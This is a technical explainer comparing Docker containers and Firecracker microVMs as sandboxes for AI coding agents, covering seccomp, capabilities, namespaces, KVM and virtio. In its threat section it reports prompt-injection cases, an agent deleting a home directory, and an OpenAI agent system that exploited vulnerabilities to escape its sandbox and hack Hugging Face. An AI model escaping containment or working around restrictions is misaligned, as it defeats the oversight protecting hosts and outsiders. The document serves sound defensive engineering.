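# Docker and Firecracker as Sandboxes for AI Agents: A Shared Host Kernel or a Guest Kernel behind KVM

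## What an agent sandbox must contain, and where the kernel sits

A sandbox is a confined environment in which a program can run without free access to the rest of the machine. Developers have long used sandboxes for web pages and for code that strangers upload to a server. They now also use them for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act as well as write text. A coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex works largely through a shell, the text interface for giving commands to an operating system. Docker and Firecracker are two common foundations for its sandbox. Docker runs programs in containers, which are groups of processes that the machine's own Linux kernel keeps apart from everything else. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) released as open-source software in 2018, starts a small virtual machine, or microVM, with its own kernel. "Docker"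 here means containers, not the company's separate agent product, Docker Sandboxes, which runs each session in a microVM, as Docker's *Why MicroVMs* explains.

A coding agent installs packages, compiles programs, starts servers and runs tests, and many of these steps are easier if it is root inside its sandbox. Without a sandbox, its commands run with the permissions of the person who started it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes such agents as running arbitrary code by design, since an agent that writes software has to run it to see whether it works.

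Checking each command before it runs is not enough, because the agent's software can't see what a program does after a command starts it. A person who has to approve every step also gets used to approving. NVIDIA therefore puts the controls in the operating system, where they cover every process however it started. Many users have no such layer. In an informal survey reported in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than 40% of coding-agent users ran their agents in a sandbox. The survey covered only 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents, and drew largely on the author's own networks, so the figure is weak evidence at best.

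### Mistakes, hostile code and deliberate escapes

Agents can do damage in quite different ways, and each puts a different part of the sandbox under strain.

An agent can do harm by mistake, without any attacker. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* retells a GitHub report of 28 November 2025 in which Claude Code had created a directory named `~`, which a shell reads as the user's home directory. When the agent later tried to delete that directory, the shell substituted the real home directory, and the command deleted it instead. Docker counted at least ten publicly documented incidents across six AI coding tools between October 2024 and February 2026, and attributes all of them to agents with insufficient boundaries. Docker sells a sandbox, and a count of public reports can't give a rate. Still, even a simple sandbox can prevent a mistake like the tilde deletion, because an ordinary deletion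 can't reach a home directory that isn't inside the sandbox. A project folder that the user has shared with the sandbox remains exposed, whichever technology enforces the boundary.

Hostile code comes from an attacker. It may arrive in a package, for example when a model invents a plausible package name that an attacker has already used to publish malware. It may also arrive through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a repository, a pull request or a reply from an outside tool. NVIDIA treats indirect prompt injection as the main threat to coding agents. A guide to agent security by Software Mansion, a software consultancy, describes a case from February 2026 in which text in an attacker-controlled issue reached an AI-powered workflow of the coding tool Cline and eventually led to the publication of a malicious package.

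Much hostile code can do harm without leaving the sandbox or exploiting a kernel flaw. If the project folder contains an access token and the network is open, the code can read the token and send it out in ordinary requests. In the shared folder, it can also write to a settings file that a program on the host will later execute.

A deliberate escape is an attempt, malicious or not, to break the sandbox boundary and gain the power to read, change or run things on the host from inside the sandbox. Hostile code can attempt this once it is inside, and so can an agent that meets a restriction during its task and looks for a way around it. Prasakis gives the example of an autonomous agent system at OpenAI that exploited a chain of vulnerabilities it had found, got out of its sandbox and the local networks onto the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He calls the hacking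 inadvertent.

The OpenAI case also involved network controls, which a comparison of kernels can easily leave out. Prasakis describes a "south" boundary between the sandbox and its host, and a "north" boundary between the sandbox and all other machines. The south boundary protects the host's files and programs, while the north boundary keeps the sandbox's data from leaking and protects outsiders from the agent.

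Prasakis assumes that the agent is hostile and fully privileged inside the sandbox, whether because of an injected instruction or a hallucination. This is sensible for someone building a boundary, who has to plan for the worst case. But separating the two causes is useful when comparing Docker with Firecracker, because the position of the kernel matters much more to a deliberate escape than to a mistaken deletion. NVIDIA makes a similar distinction in its list of controls. It requires limits on outgoing connections, writes outside the project folder and writes to configuration files, but only recommends a separate kernel.

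### Kernels, system calls and the power of root

The kernel is the lowest layer of software on a machine and has full access to the hardware. Other programs run as processes, and the processor restricts what each one can do. The textbook chapter *The Kernel Abstraction* explains this mechanism as a single bit in a processor register that selects kernel mode or user mode. The processor executes any instruction in kernel mode, but in user mode it blocks privileged instructions, such as those that change which memory a program can reach, and access to memory outside the process's own region. A hardware timer interrupts the running program every few milliseconds and returns control to the kernel, so a process stuck in a loop can't monopolize the processor. If a process attempts something forbidden, the processor raises an exception and the kernel usually ends the process.

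An ordinary process therefore cannot read a disk or send a network packet on its own. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. To read a file, the program executes a special instruction that switches the processor into kernel mode and jumps to an entry point that the kernel has set in advance. The kernel checks whether this user may read this file, fetches the data, copies it into the program's memory and switches back to user mode. The entry point must be fixed because a program that could jump anywhere in the kernel could land just after the permission check and skip it.

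Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel", and its list includes calls to open files, start processes, connect to other machines and mount disks. According to Arpaci-Dusseau's *Mechanism*, most operating systems offer a few hundred calls. Each one runs kernel code with the hardware's protection switched off, so an error in that code can corrupt the disk or an unrelated program's memory, or crash the machine.

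Running as root is different from running in kernel mode. A root process still runs in user mode and makes system calls, but on a traditional Unix system the kernel skips its permission checks for any process whose effective user ID is 0. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's privileges into capabilities, which an administrator can grant or withhold one at a time. The Linux *capabilities(7)* man page lists, among others, CAP_CHOWN, which lets a process change the ownership of any file; CAP_NET_ADMIN, which covers network interfaces and firewall rules; and CAP_SYS_MODULE, which lets a process load code into the running kernel.

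Linux capabilities divide root's privileges unevenly. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations, from mounting file systems to administering device drivers, that according to the manual it can plausibly be called "the new root". An agent running as root in its sandbox may therefore have nearly all of root's privileges or few of them, depending on which capabilities it holds and which kernel they apply to.

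An attack surface is everything in a system that a hostile program can interact with and might exploit. gVisor is a Google sandbox that answers a program's system calls with its own code. Its documentation, *Security Model*, sorts the routes of attack into classes. The most common are faults behind the system-call interface. Others involve the way the kernel or hardware responds to events such as interrupts, or side channels, where one program infers another's data from shared hardware. A vulnerable service that the sandbox can reach over the network is another route, and no choice of kernel design will fix it. Code size alone is a poor measure of an attack surface, since a large piece of code may be out of the attacker's reach and a small one may contain an exploitable flaw. But an attacker can't exploit code that the sandbox makes unreachable, and Docker and Firecracker differ in which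 code they leave reachable.

### Which kernel the agent's code calls

The host kernel runs on the physical machine or rented server and controls its hardware. A container has no kernel of its own, so it uses the host's. Docker uses the host kernel to give the container's processes their own view of files, process numbers and network interfaces, and it removes most of root's capabilities. But each system call from the agent's programs still goes to the host kernel.

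A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and can run a second operating system. With the help of the processor's virtualization features, such as Intel's VT-x, each virtual machine gets its own virtual hardware, memory tables and kernel, called the guest kernel. On the host, a program called a virtual machine monitor (VMM) sets up the machine, manages its memory and handles its input and output, such as disk and network traffic. Firecracker is a VMM that relies on KVM, the part of the Linux host kernel that operates the processor's virtualization features.

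*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which AWS engineers presented the system, compares the two designs in a two-part diagram. The container half has untrusted code at the top, a layer of restrictions beneath it and the host kernel at the bottom. The untrusted code calls the host kernel directly, perhaps with some calls forbidden. It also works directly with the host's file systems and its page cache, the memory in which the kernel keeps recently read file data. In the virtual-machine half, the untrusted code calls a guest kernel instead. The VMM, which may have its own sandbox, and then KVM sit between the guest kernel and the host kernel.

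Agache and colleagues treat Firecracker's guest kernel as untrusted, so it doesn't count as a layer of protection for the host. Untrusted code can generally use all of the guest kernel's features, and the design assumes that an attacker may already control it. This is a realistic assumption for an agent with root, since root in an ordinary virtual machine can often load code into the guest kernel without exploiting anything. The host's security therefore depends on the layers below the guest kernel, which are the processor's virtualization features, KVM and the VMM.

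When an agent's program reads a file in a container, it makes a system call to the host kernel, which checks the permissions, runs its own file-system code and returns the data. In a Firecracker microVM, the program makes the same system call to the guest kernel, which runs its own file-system code and works out which blocks of its virtual disk it needs. If those blocks aren't already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests them from the VMM, which reads them from a file or device on the host through a system call of its own. The host kernel still does work for the agent, but the agent's program can't choose the host system call or fill in its arguments, and the host never has to interpret the guest's directories and file names. Agache and colleagues say they offer the guest disk blocks instead of direct access to the host's file system for security, because file systems are large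 and complex code.

An operator can also narrow a container's access to the host kernel by forbidding system calls, but each forbidden call may break some program. A trivial Linux program makes 15 different system calls. A typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04 needed 224, along with 52 variants of one catch-all call for controlling devices, according to measurements that Agache and colleagues cite. Choosing which calls to forbid is difficult for a coding agent, because nobody knows in advance which compiler, database or test suite it will install. In a virtual machine, the guest kernel can offer all its features without changing what the host exposes. Docker also acknowledges in its security documentation that a container's default capabilities and shared directories may isolate it incompletely, either by themselves or in combination with a kernel vulnerability.

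A virtual machine can still present a large target, depending on its VMM. QEMU, a general-purpose VMM, had more than 1.4 million lines of code in 2020 and could require up to 270 different system calls, and KVM added another 120,000 lines. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines, partly because it supports less hardware. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) mentions USB, displays, speakers and microphones among the devices its developers never implemented. These figures are six years old and come from AWS, which makes Firecracker, but they still show a large difference between the two VMMs.

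gVisor's documentation makes the same point from the side of a competitor. Code in the host kernel that imitates a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and a fault in it carries the same risk. VMMs also frequently run without a sandbox of their own, so that a successful attack on one, though rare, may open the whole system. Firecracker's developers ship a companion program, the jailer, for this situation. In the 2020 version it restricted the Firecracker process to 24 system calls and 30 device-control requests, 22 of which KVM itself required.

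## How Docker separates processes on one kernel

Docker starts a container as an ordinary process and has the host kernel apply several separate restrictions to it. The Linux kernel has no single object that corresponds to a container. Namespaces determine what the process can see, and cgroups limit how much processor time and memory it can use. Capabilities, a seccomp filter and a security profile determine which operations the kernel will perform for it. Docker's programs set up these restrictions before the agent starts, and the host kernel enforces them from then on.

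### From `docker run` to the agent's first instruction

A developer starts an agent by typing `docker run` and the name of an image. The image contains the agent's program files, its libraries and usually the files of a small Linux distribution, but no kernel. The `docker` command sends a request to the Docker daemon, a background program that normally runs as root. The daemon downloads the image if necessary, combines the developer's options with its own defaults and passes the resulting configuration to containerd, another background program, which manages running containers. containerd is normally a separate process, although Docker's release notes list an experimental option, added in July 2026, to run it inside the daemon (Docker, 2026).

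containerd starts a small helper program, the shim, and the shim runs runc. runc asks the kernel for the namespaces and restrictions, working from a configuration file that lists them all. People usually call runc the container runtime. A developer at Moby, the open-source project behind Docker's engine, objects that in containerd's design the shim is the runtime and runc only an implementation detail. runc does in fact exit once the agent is running, while the shim stays behind to pass on output and report how the agent ended.

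In between, runc does the following:

1. It starts a child process and puts it into the container's cgroup, so that the limits also cover everything the child starts later.
2. The child moves into new namespaces.
3. In its new mount namespace, it assembles the container's file system from the image, a writable layer on top and any host folders that the developer has shared. It then makes this the root directory and detaches the host's old root.
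4. It sets the container's host name and hides or write-protects sensitive files in `/proc` and `/sys`, the directories through which the kernel publishes its state and settings.
5. It selects the AppArmor profile or SELinux label, which takes effect when the next program starts.
6. It installs the seccomp filter and gives up the capabilities that the container should not have.
7. It makes the system call `execve`, which replaces the child's own program with the agent's. The processor then runs the agent's first instruction.

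With Docker's default settings, the child installs the filter in the sixth step while it still has CAP_SYS_ADMIN, because the kernel would otherwise require the "no new privileges" setting, which Docker leaves off. The filter therefore also applies to the last part of runc's own work. Moby once had to permit some of the calls that change file ownership in Docker's profile so that the container could start.

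Options to `docker run` set a container's cgroup limits. In a copy of the daemon's source code that NetApp publishes, the processor limit applies to each period of 100 milliseconds. A container allowed 1.5 processors gets 150 milliseconds of processor time per period, added up over all cores. Once it has used that up, the kernel makes its processes wait for the next period. Other options cap the memory and the number of processes. Docker sets none of these limits unless the user requests them, so a default container has a cgroup but can still use as much of the machine as the kernel will give it.

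### What each namespace separates

Docker creates a network namespace, which gives the container its own network interfaces, and several others. The table leaves the network aside.

| Namespace | What the container has to itself | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| PID | Process numbers and the list of visible processes | The scheduler; the host also sees all the container's processes |
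| Mount | The set of mounted file systems, and so the paths that exist | File-system code, the page cache and any shared folder |
| User (off by default) | The meaning of user IDs, group IDs and capabilities | The user IDs themselves, unless an administrator turns remapping on |
| IPC | Shared-memory segments, semaphores and message queues | Files and sockets in shared folders, through which programs can still communicate |
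| UTS | The host name and domain name | The kernel and its version number |
| cgroup | The view of its place in the cgroup hierarchy | The hierarchy itself, in which the host sets the limits |

The mount namespace protects the developer's home directory from a mistaken deletion, because that path doesn't exist in the container. A shared project folder is the host's own folder, not a copy, so every change takes effect on the host immediately.

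Docker used to let one container join another's inter-process communication (IPC) namespace without any preparation. Since a change in Moby's *daemon* code, the operator has to mark the container being joined as shareable when creating it. The cgroup namespace became private later, and only on systems with cgroup version 2. Suda (2019) explained in *cgroup2* that making it private on version 1 would have broken existing set-ups, while the move to version 2 was going to break things anyway. The UTS (Unix time-sharing) namespace only keeps a container from renaming the host. An agent in a default container can't rename the container either, because that requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

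In May 2026 Docker began giving containers a private time namespace by default on kernels that support it. A time namespace lets a container have its own values for the clocks that count from the machine's start. Containers still share the machine's date and time of day, and its kernel keyring, which stores passwords and encryption keys. No namespace covers these two, so Docker's seccomp filter blocks the system calls that set the date or use the keyring.

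### One process with two numbers

PID namespaces form a tree with the host's at the top. The kernel gives each process a number in its own namespace and one in every namespace above it. An agent might be process 1 in its container and 48213 on the host, and a test server it starts might be process 27 in the container and 48377 on the host.

Suppose a database is running on the host as process 3100, and the agent, which is root in its container, tries to end it by sending a signal to process 3100. The kernel looks up that number in the agent's own PID namespace. If the container has a process 3100, that process receives the signal. Otherwise, the kernel returns a "no such process" error without checking the agent's permissions. No other number would reach the database either, because it has no PID in the container's namespace.

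An administrator on the host, however, can see both 48213 and 48377, and can signal, trace or kill either of them. `docker stop` sends process 1 a request to terminate, then a kill signal if the process is still running after ten seconds. The kill signal is often necessary because the kernel blocks most signals to process 1 of a PID namespace unless its program has set up a handler for them, but it lets through a kill signal from the host. When process 1 ends, the kernel also kills everything else in its PID namespace, including any server that the agent left running in the background.

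### What user ID 0 means

Docker doesn't create a user namespace unless an administrator configures one. Without one, user ID 0 (root) in the container is also user ID 0 on the host. If an agent running as root creates a file in a shared project folder, the file belongs to the host's root, and the developer may need administrator rights to edit it.

The agent still has much less power than root on the host, because it lacks most capabilities and most of the host's files have no path in its mount namespace. But its user ID doesn't restrict it. If a fault exposed the host's files to the agent, the kernel would treat it as root when checking their ordinary permissions.

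With a user namespace, the kernel translates user IDs, typically mapping user 0 in the container to user 100000 on the host, user 1 to 100001, and so on. Inside the container, the agent can still install packages and change the owner of files, because the container's files belong to the mapped users. On the host, user 100000 is an ordinary user who owns nothing outside the container. The agent's capabilities also apply only to resources that belong to its user namespace.

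Remapping is an improvement, but it makes shared folders awkward. If a project folder belongs to user 1000 on the host, the agent no longer runs as the folder's owner and may not be able to write to it. Docker's own tools have also had trouble with remapping. In 2026 alone, Docker fixed two bugs that occurred only with remapping on. A copy command gave files the wrong owner, and an image build failed on files not owned by root.

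### Capabilities and the seccomp filter

Docker's default set contains 14 of the roughly 40 Linux capabilities:

- For files, a container gets CAP_CHOWN, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, CAP_FOWNER, CAP_FSETID, CAP_SETFCAP and CAP_MKNOD. They let root change owners, ignore permission settings and create device files.
- CAP_SETUID, CAP_SETGID and CAP_SETPCAP let a program switch to another user or group and reduce its own privileges.
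- CAP_KILL, CAP_SYS_CHROOT and CAP_AUDIT_WRITE allow it to signal other users' processes, change its root directory and write to the audit log.
- CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE and CAP_NET_RAW allow it to open low-numbered ports and send hand-made packets.

The default capabilities are roughly what a package manager or web server needs when it runs as root. Some of them would be dangerous without the other layers. CAP_KILL cannot be used on a process that has no process ID in the container, and CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE gives access only to files that have a path there. A container can use CAP_MKNOD to create a device file for the host's disk, but the cgroup's device rules prevent it from opening the file. The default set leaves out the capabilities for loading kernel modules, mounting file systems, configuring networks, setting the clock and restarting the machine.

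The kernel checks capabilities inside the code for a particular operation, but it runs the seccomp filter earlier, at the start of every system call. The filter is a small program that takes the call's number and arguments as input and decides whether the call goes ahead. Docker's default filter is an allowlist, so a call that isn't on the list fails with a permission error. Under this filter, containers can't use system calls newly added to the kernel until a maintainer adds them to the list.

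Docker states that the profile disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls and calls it "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility". That count was already in Docker (2015), an early version of the same page, after an edit in February 2016, so the code is a better guide. In a version from before the 2026 changes, Docker's *profiles/seccomp/default_linux.go* allows about 350 system call names unconditionally. These include 32-bit variants and several generations of the same call, so the number can't be compared with the 300.

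The profile allows other calls only under certain conditions. For instance, a program may use `clone` to start a new process but not to create a new namespace. The filter can block only the second use because the request for a namespace is in one of the call's arguments. A newer call, `clone3`, puts the same information in memory and passes only its address, and the filter can't read the memory at that address. The profile therefore makes `clone3` fail with a "not implemented" error, and programs fall back to `clone`, as Moby intended.

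The profile also depends on the container's capabilities. Granting a container CAP_SYS_ADMIN makes the filter allow 23 more system calls, including those that mount file systems and join other namespaces. One careless option can therefore weaken both the capability limits and the system call filter.

Docker blocks system calls for different reasons. Many blocked calls, such as those for loading a module or a replacement kernel, already require a capability that the container lacks, so the filter adds a second layer of protection. Docker blocks the three calls of io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, because attackers can exploit vulnerabilities in it to break out of containers. It restricts `personality`, which makes Linux imitate other Unix systems, because the code behind the unusual settings is poorly tested. Moby decided to let all calls that change file ownership through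 the filter and rely on capabilities to restrict them, because the filter's partial list of these calls had caused failures on Arm processors.

Linux distributions normally use either AppArmor or SELinux, which adds checks at a third point, when the kernel is about to create or open something, regardless of which system call led there. For example, Docker's default AppArmor profile forbids mounting and writing to many kernel settings in `/proc` and `/sys`. On SELinux systems the protection is weaker by default, because the administrator has to turn on Docker's SELinux support.

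### Blocking calls without breaking programs

A profile that has to suit every container, whatever it runs, will end up allowing roughly the system calls that a whole distribution needs. Agache and colleagues cite a figure of 224 for Ubuntu 15.04. That measurement is more than ten years old, and both the kernel and its programs have changed since, but it still gives the order of magnitude.

There is still a good argument for blocking system calls that few programs use. Agache and colleagues reasonably expect these calls to have more bugs, citing a study that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code. Blocking rare calls should therefore make a disproportionate share of the bugs unreachable while breaking few programs, though it is hard to know which calls are rare.

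Docker has tried to block obsolete types of socket, the endpoints that programs use to communicate. Linux supports many types, some for networks that hardly anyone still runs. Moby's *Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile* restricted containers to a handful of common ones, on the grounds that the obsolete code was less likely to have been properly audited. Cormack withdrew the change in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"* because 32-bit programs can create sockets through an older call, `socketcall`, which keeps the socket type in memory where the filter can't read it. A block that covered only the newer call would have been easy to get around.

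The same problem returned with more at stake on 29 April 2026, when researchers disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the kernel code that gives programs access to encryption through a socket type called AF_ALG. Any process that could open such a socket could alter the kernel's cached copies of files, and Docker's default profiles allowed containers to open one. The only real fix was a new kernel, which many distributions did not have ready. Docker (2026) describes what its engineers did in the meantime.

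They first changed the seccomp filter. Version 29.4.2 of Docker's engine, released on 1 May, blocked AF_ALG sockets and, to close the other route, blocked `socketcall` altogether. The maintainers predicted in Moby's *Releases* that only very old 32-bit programs would suffer. But every 32-bit Go program uses `socketcall`, as do many older games and Windows programs that run through Wine, so all of these lost networking in containers.

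Five days later, version 29.4.3 permitted `socketcall` again and moved that part of the block to AppArmor and SELinux, which check the socket type when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call the program used. The seccomp rule for the newer call stayed. Docker's documentation still wrongly lists `socketcall` as denied. On a host that uses neither AppArmor nor SELinux, or that runs SELinux without Docker's support for it, a program can still create the restricted sockets through `socketcall`, and only the kernel update helps. An agent's access to the host kernel can therefore differ between two machines with the same version of Docker.

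Docker blocked obsolete socket types in version 29.10.0, in November 2026, this time in both the seccomp and AppArmor profiles, according to its release notes (Docker, 2026). Security modules can also break ordinary programs. The next release, eight days later, fixed an AppArmor profile that prevented processes in the same container from signalling or tracing each other on recent versions of Ubuntu. Such a fault affects ordinary work by a coding agent, which needs signals to stop a test server and tracing to attach a debugger.

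An operator who knows the workload can tighten Docker's default restrictions by dropping more capabilities or supplying a stricter seccomp filter. This suits a web server that runs the same program for months better than it suits a coding agent, because a system call that the filter wrongly blocks looks to the agent like an unexplained software bug.

### What the layers stop when the kernel works as designed

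Despite its compromises, the default configuration stops many attacks. Suppose an agent runs as root in a default container, and an injected instruction tells it to take over the host without the help of a kernel flaw. It can't read the developer's SSH keys or browser data, because they have no path in the container. It can't kill, trace or read the memory of a host process, because host processes have no process IDs there. If it tries to mount the host's disk, the missing CAP_SYS_ADMIN and the seccomp filter both block it, and on many systems AppArmor does too. Two layers also block each attempt to load a kernel module, restart the machine or set its clock.

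The agent also can't undo these restrictions from inside the container. The kernel has no call for removing a seccomp filter, and every program the agent starts inherits it. Running a setuid-root program, which starts with root's privileges, doesn't restore the missing capabilities, because runc has also removed them from the set that later programs in the container can acquire. To join one of the host's namespaces, the agent would need CAP_SYS_ADMIN and a system call that the filter blocks.

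Docker can also contain accidents by limiting a container's memory, processor time and number of processes. If a build leaks memory or a script keeps starting copies of itself, the kernel stops it at the container's limit, and the rest of the machine keeps running.

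## How Firecracker puts a second kernel behind KVM

On the host, a microVM is a single process named `firecracker`. It appears in `ps`, the host's scheduler gives it processor time, and killing it ends the virtual machine. The agent's own processes don't appear in the host's `ps` because only the guest kernel keeps track of them. From the host, an administrator can signal individual processes in a Docker container but can only stop a microVM as a whole.

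Firecracker leaves a lot of work to the host. Agache and colleagues replaced QEMU but kept KVM, and they left scheduling, memory management and network interfaces to Linux because components like these can take decades to get right. They acknowledge that, as a result, more code has to be trustworthy. According to Firecracker's README, a microVM's security depends on a well-configured Linux host.

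### From an empty process to a running guest

A new Firecracker process opens a local socket and waits for a program on the host to configure a virtual machine. In Firecracker's getting-started guide, the operator sends separate requests for the kernel file, the disk image and the network interface, and then a request to start. Only the kernel and one disk are required. The operator can also choose how much memory, how many virtual processors and which processor features the guest has.

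To create a virtual machine, Firecracker opens `/dev/kvm`, the device file through which host programs use KVM. It then sends KVM requests with `ioctl`, the general-purpose system call for controlling devices. One request creates the virtual machine, which at first has no memory or processors.

Firecracker reserves part of its own address space, say 2 GiB, and registers it with KVM as the guest's physical memory. The host kernel normally allocates real memory for a page only when something first uses it. The Firecracker process can read and write all of the guest's memory, but the guest can't access the rest of the process's memory.

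A physical computer would now run its firmware, which looks for a disk and starts a boot program from it. Firecracker has no firmware and instead copies the kernel straight into guest memory, following Linux's boot protocol, as Last Week in AWS's *Firecracker internals* explains. It then sets the virtual processor's registers so that the first instruction to run is the kernel's entry point. This method suits Linux, but the 2020 version of Firecracker could not have booted Windows without significant changes.

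AWS recommended a guest kernel with no loadable modules and almost no drivers except those for Firecracker's few devices. It was 4.0 MB compressed, compared with 6.7 MB for the standard Ubuntu 18.04 kernel, which came with another 44 MB of modules. An agent that runs Docker inside the microVM may need a fuller kernel. Using one doesn't remove a layer of protection for the host, because Firecracker's design already treats the guest kernel as hostile.

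The disk image is a file on the host that contains a complete file system, such as ext4. Firecracker opens the file but never interprets the file system. The guest kernel does that after it boots, then runs the first program it finds there.

Browserbase's *What is Firecracker* describes three kinds of thread in the Firecracker process. An API thread answers configuration requests, a VMM thread emulates the devices, and each virtual processor has its own vCPU thread. The API thread takes no part in the guest's ordinary work, and an operator can switch it off by supplying a configuration file instead.

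### Guest mode and the VM exit

A vCPU thread starts the guest with another `ioctl` request. KVM loads the guest's registers and switches the processor into guest mode, a hardware virtualization feature. Guest mode has its own kernel mode, where the guest kernel runs, and its own user mode, where the agent's programs run.

When an agent's program makes a system call, the processor switches from the guest's user mode to the guest's kernel mode. It stays in guest mode throughout, and neither KVM nor the rest of the host kernel runs any code for the call. Most of the agent's work therefore runs directly on the processor, without KVM translating or inspecting the instructions.

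Control returns to the host through a VM exit. The processor stops the guest, saves its state and continues in KVM at a point KVM set in advance. Exits are caused by some privileged instructions, by access to an address with no memory behind it, and by hardware interrupts meant for the host. The host can therefore always use its timer to take back the processor, even from a guest kernel stuck in a loop with its own interrupts switched off.

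According to Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM*, KVM handles most exits itself, except those that concern input and output. If Firecracker has to emulate a device before the guest can continue, KVM ends the vCPU thread's request and reports the reason for the exit. The thread handles the exit and makes the request again, repeating this loop for as long as it runs.

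A hostile guest can choose when to cause an exit and what its registers contain at that moment, so the KVM code that handles exits is part of the attack surface. That code runs in the host's kernel mode.

### The second layer of page tables

Programs on a modern computer use virtual addresses. The processor translates these into physical memory addresses, usually in pages of 4 KiB, using page tables that the kernel maintains. A program can't reach a page that has no entry in its tables.

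In a virtual machine, the processor translates memory addresses in two steps. The guest kernel's page tables turn a program's address into an address in the guest's physical memory. A second set of tables, which KVM maintains, turns that into an address in the host's physical memory. For example, the guest's tables might map a program's buffer to guest page 5,000, and KVM's tables might map that page to host page 812,344.

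An attacker who controls the guest kernel can rewrite the guest's page tables, but those tables can only produce guest-physical addresses, which the processor then looks up in KVM's tables. KVM's tables lie outside the guest's memory, so the guest has no address for them and can't change them. KVM protects the host's memory by giving the guest no address for it, much as Docker protects a host file by giving the container no path to it.

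If the second set of tables has no entry for an address the guest accesses, the access causes a VM exit. If the guest is touching a page of its memory for the first time, KVM finds a real page, adds the entry and lets the guest continue. If the address belongs to a virtual device, the access is a message to that device.

### Writing 4 KiB to a file

Suppose a test program that the agent has started writes 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) to a log file it has already opened.

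In a Docker container, the host kernel runs all the code that handles the agent's `write` call. The seccomp filter allows the call because practically every program needs it. Docker typically builds the container's root directory as an overlay of the image and the writable layer, so the kernel's overlay code passes the write on to the host's actual file system, for example ext4. The kernel copies the data into its page cache and returns. Some seconds later, or immediately if the program requests it, ext4 chooses disk blocks, updates its records and passes the data to the disk driver.

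In a microVM, the program makes the same call, but the guest kernel receives it. The guest's ext4 code copies the data into the guest's page cache and returns. The host kernel has not yet run any file-system code. If the program deletes the log file a second later, the data may never reach the host.

When the guest kernel does write the data to its disk, it uses virtio, a standard for exchanging data with virtual devices through shared memory:

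1. The guest's ext4 code chooses a place on the virtual disk, for instance eight sectors of 512 bytes starting at sector 81,920.
2. The guest's disk driver puts a request into a queue in guest memory, which Firecracker can also read. The request contains the operation, the starting sector and the address of the data.
3. The driver writes to an address that belongs to the virtual disk. This causes a VM exit. KVM recognizes the address, wakes the VMM thread and sends the virtual processor back to its work.
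4. The VMM thread reads the request and checks that the data lies in guest memory and the sectors lie on the disk. It then writes the 4,096 bytes into the backing file on the host, starting 40 MiB from the beginning (81,920 × 512 bytes).
5. The host's file system handles this like any other program's write to an open file.
6. The VMM thread notes the result in the queue, and KVM delivers an interrupt to tell the guest that the request is complete.

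The two systems differ even more in other file operations. In a container, the agent can rename, lock or link files and set extended attributes on them, and each operation has its own code in the host kernel. In a microVM, a rename reaches the host as a few changed blocks in the same backing file, and a lock doesn't reach the host.

A hostile guest kernel can use the virtio queue to directly influence the VMM, a program on the host. The guest can fill the queue with impossible sector numbers, addresses outside its memory or lists that never end. It can also change a request while the VMM thread is reading it. The VMM therefore has to copy each value before checking it, or the guest could swap in another one after the check. This is easier to get right because there is little code. In 2020, Firecracker's entire virtio disk implementation took about 1,400 lines.

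The second kernel also makes it harder to tell when data has reached the disk. A program that must not lose data has its kernel flush the data to disk. In a microVM, the guest kernel has to pass the flush request to the host, because the data may still be in the host's page cache. The 2020 version of Firecracker didn't implement the flush, so a host crash could destroy data that the guest treated as saved. Current versions let the operator turn on flushing for each disk.

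### A disk instead of a shared folder

AWS's engineers derived Firecracker from crosvm, the VMM of Google's Chrome OS, and removed more than half of its code. This included support for 9p, a protocol that lets a guest use a directory on the host. A shared directory would have exposed the host's file-system code to the agent again.

For a coding agent, a virtual disk is less convenient than a project folder shared with a Docker container, because someone has to put the project onto a disk image or copy it in over a connection, and then fetch the results. Copying improves security because a mistaken deletion in the guest destroys only the guest's copy, and hostile code can't plant a settings file in the real folder until somebody copies the results back.

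Fetching the agent's results can expose the host. The quickest way is to mount the agent's disk image on the host, but the host kernel's file-system code then has to interpret a disk on which the agent could have set every byte. Firecracker's developers wanted to keep that code away from the guest. It is safer to have the guest send the files or to mount the image in another microVM.

### The devices a guest has today

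In 2020 Firecracker imitated network and disk devices, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, while QEMU could imitate more than 40 devices. The serial port took around 250 lines of code and the keyboard controller fewer than 50. The list has since grown. Firecracker's release notes for version 1.14.0, of December 2025, add two devices that concern memory. The main devices are now these:

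| Device | Use in the guest | What is behind it on the host |
|---|---|---|
| virtio-block | A disk | A backing file or a host disk |
| virtio-net | A network interface | A TAP device |
| virtio-vsock | A direct connection to programs on the host | A local socket |
| virtio-pmem | A disk whose contents the guest can address like memory | A file in Firecracker's address space |
| virtio-mem | Extra memory while the guest is running | Memory of the Firecracker process |
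| virtio-balloon | Giving unused memory back | The host's memory manager |
| virtio-rng | Random numbers | The host's random number generator |
| Serial port | A text console | Firecracker's own input and output |
| Keyboard controller (partial) | Signalling a restart | Firecracker, which then exits |

Firecracker can limit operations and bytes per second for each disk and network interface. Every request uses processor time in the VMM and the host kernel, and AWS does not trust the guest to limit its own requests. Version 1.16.0, released in June 2026, added an optional limit for the serial console.

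Since version 1.13.0, according to Firecracker's release notes, operators can turn on PCI, the bus through which a PC normally finds and addresses its devices, with the option `--enable-pci`. All virtio devices then use it. Without the option, Firecracker uses its older method, MMIO, in which each device occupies a range of guest addresses. Agache and colleagues list PCI among the things that Firecracker leaves out, which is now out of date.

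Firecracker's PCI bus is virtual, like the devices on it, so turning it on doesn't give the guest any real hardware. bchalios, who contributed the code, said the reason for adding PCI was efficiency, since PCI devices can use a faster kind of interrupt. A design proposal in Firecracker's repository said full PCI support might slow down booting and use more memory, and suggested making it optional.

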